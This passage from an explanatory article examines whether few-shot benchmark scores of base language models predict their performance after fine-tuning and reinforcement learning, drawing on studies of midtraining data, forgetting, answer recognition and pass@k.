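| None | 52.7 | 75.6 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 76.1 | 37.3 | Not run |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 76.5 | 46.7 | Not run |
| Both | 64.1 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The averages after further training include harder tests, such as competition mathematics, so the lower numbers don't mean that the models got worse.

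The few-shot average correctly put the models trained on the large collection well ahead of the others. However, the two best models were almost tied before fine-tuning (64.09 and 64.07) and more than four points apart after it. Their averages were almost equal before fine-tuning even though the model trained on both collections was three points behind in mathematics and almost three ahead in code.

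On ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and RACE (a reading test) alone, the four models' scores were within 1.2 points of each other. These scores put the models in the same order as after fine-tuning, but the gaps are small enough to be chance. After reinforcement learning, the models at the two ends of that order were almost 19 points apart, and their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were 12% and 45%.

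Part of that gap may reflect practice at writing long answers. Before fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data averaged 47.1% on MMLU and MMLU Pro, and the model with both collections averaged 54.5%. After reinforcement learning, they averaged 38.9% and 64.9%. The weaker model probably did not lose that much knowledge, and it may have had trouble giving its answers in the expected form. But fine-tuning it on twice as much data raised its average only to 34.0, still below all the others, so the lack of practice was not easy to make up.

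Another possible explanation for the tie-breaking result is that the best model had already seen the fine-tuning collection in pretraining, which may have helped it specifically with that fine-tuning. The model trained on the small collection alone had seen it too and did much worse, but the small collection's 1.2 million examples had to fill about 200 billion tokens, so training must have repeated them many times. One training run per mixture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

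### Midtraining data and reinforcement learning

In one set of experiments, the model with the lowest few-shot scores became the best after reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, gave Meta's Llama 3.2 models 200 billion tokens of midtraining, mostly on mathematical web pages. They then split the training into three branches of 20 billion tokens each, which differed mainly in their worked solutions. One branch had long solutions with self-correction, one had short solutions, and one had a mixture. Finally, they trained each branch by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These are the few-shot averages before that last stage:

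| Branch | 1 billion parameters, four main tests | 3 billion, four main tests | 3 billion, nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions | 16.1 | 23.5 | 55.3 |
| Short solutions | 21.6 | 25.5 | 56.3 |
| Mixture of both | 21.1 | 27.3 | 56.6 |

With three billion parameters, the branch trained on long solutions had the lowest average scores before reinforcement learning but scored slightly higher than the others afterward, especially on hard problems. It was behind both before and after with one billion parameters. A plausible reason for the reversal is that the solved examples in a few-shot prompt are short, so a model has little chance to use what it has learned about long solutions. But the final differences were small, and one of the four main tests has only 40 questions.

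The choice of mathematical web pages had a similar effect. After 20 billion tokens of midtraining, models trained on two versions of the MegaMath corpus had slightly better few-shot scores than one trained on FineMath, another collection of mathematical pages. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath models considerably but the FineMath model only marginally. The FineMath model had started to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. A few-shot test can easily miss this weakness because its solved examples show the model what a finished answer looks like.

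Wang, Zhou and colleagues also compared checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of midtraining. The two checkpoints had about equal few-shot scores, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. The extra data may not be the only cause, because the learning rate was also lower by the end. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the learning rate alone can affect later results. Models whose learning rate was lowered during pretraining scored slightly better before fine-tuning, but models trained without that decrease did better afterwards.

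A high base score doesn't show how much a model will gain from further training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared three models. The first had one billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. The second was the same size but was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics. The third had four billion parameters and the same training data as the first. It solved more competition problems than the first model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from that training. Adding the mathematics-rich data made the gain substantially larger.

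Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the first model's scores on six general tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. A ranking of corpora by such tests may therefore stay much the same after reinforcement learning, even if it predicts little about which model will become good at mathematics.

A source that makes up too little of the pretraining data to have much effect on a model's average score can still determine what the model learns from further training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems. During pretraining, problems set in one context, such as animals in a zoo, needed up to 20 operations, while problems set in a second context needed only two. Reinforcement learning then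 used both contexts equally. When the second context had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. Real corpora are far more varied, so the 1% threshold may not apply to them.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Some effects of a pretraining mixture appear only when a fine-tuned model is trained again. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that a model is less likely to forget a skill during later training if a few per cent of its pretraining data was relevant to that skill. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a fuller account of the same work.

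They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, the pretraining data also included part or all of a collection of music texts, which had between 30 and 300 million tokens. They then trained every model on the music texts until it stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry. Just before the chemistry stage, all the models predicted music texts about equally well. Afterwards, the models pretrained on more music text had lost less of that ability.

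More music data overall can't fully explain the benefit. In another experiment, every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the later music stage. Moving texts from the music stage to pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after that stage, but better at it after they were trained on chemistry. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model store a skill in more specialised features, which later training is less likely to disturb. They found similar benefits with instruction data and with billion-parameter models.

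All these results are reported as losses, because models this small score close to chance on most tasks. The base models would probably have differed on a music test, since only some had seen the music collection, but standard few-shot suites don't include a music test. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, also reports better specialised performance and less forgetting when developers mix specialised data into pretraining instead of saving it for fine-tuning.

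The training algorithm also affects forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a short midtraining stage with a different optimiser reduced a billion-parameter Olmo model's forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### Asking a base model to recognise a good answer

Skill at open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice is hard to test in a base model because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that scores on MMLU and similar tests correlated only weakly with how well the finished versions of published models did on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

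One proposed test checks whether a base model can recognise a good answer before it can write one. A language model writes a response that meets every item on a list of criteria, then a second response of similar length that fails one to five of them. The base model is shown two solved examples, then both responses, labelled A and B, and has to pick the better one. On a test of complex instructions, base models' accuracy correlated at 0.91 with the same models' scores after further training.

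The method looks promising for choosing between base models, but the evidence that it works for choosing between corpora is weaker. The published models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters and differ in age, design and later training, so any good measure of general strength might correlate highly with the results. In a more direct check, the method correctly predicted that a newer four-billion-parameter Qwen model would beat an older seven-billion-parameter one after reinforcement learning. Small models that can't yet answer with letters would probably fail this test.

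### Sampling many answers

Another approach is to let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. The measure can separate models with equal accuracy. Suppose that model A has a 2% chance of solving every problem, while model B always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, but with 32 attempts model A reaches 48% and model B is still at 2%. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a model happens to produce, so model A has far more to learn from.

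Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. This was true across checkpoints and, for competition mathematics, across their three pretraining set-ups. They suggest measuring the base model's pass@k before starting reinforcement learning, as a check that takes little compute. But many of the points in the comparison come from successive checkpoints of the same run, and later checkpoints tend to be better by any measure. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that pass@32 predicts how corpora will rank after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy does.

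A base model's pass@k is also not an upper limit on what it can learn. When the billion-parameter model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and substantially raised its pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. How useful pass@k is may therefore depend on which kind of training follows. Results also varied by random seed, and with certain seeds reinforcement learning failed to improve some of the early checkpoints.

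On the artificial arithmetic problems, many-sample scores stopped being informative when they were near zero. On problems with up to ten operations, like those in pretraining, the base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum, and reinforcement learning improved only pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the base model's pass@128 was near zero, but reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations still raised it, so the near-zero score didn't mean that the model couldn't learn to solve the longer problems.

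A model given many attempts can also succeed by guessing. Random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@32 of more than 99.9%, so the measure is useless for tests such as MMLU and can be misleading for arithmetic problems with small whole-number answers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this by counting an answer as correct only if every step was right. They could check the steps automatically because software had generated the problems. Automatic checking is much harder for GSM8K or MATH.
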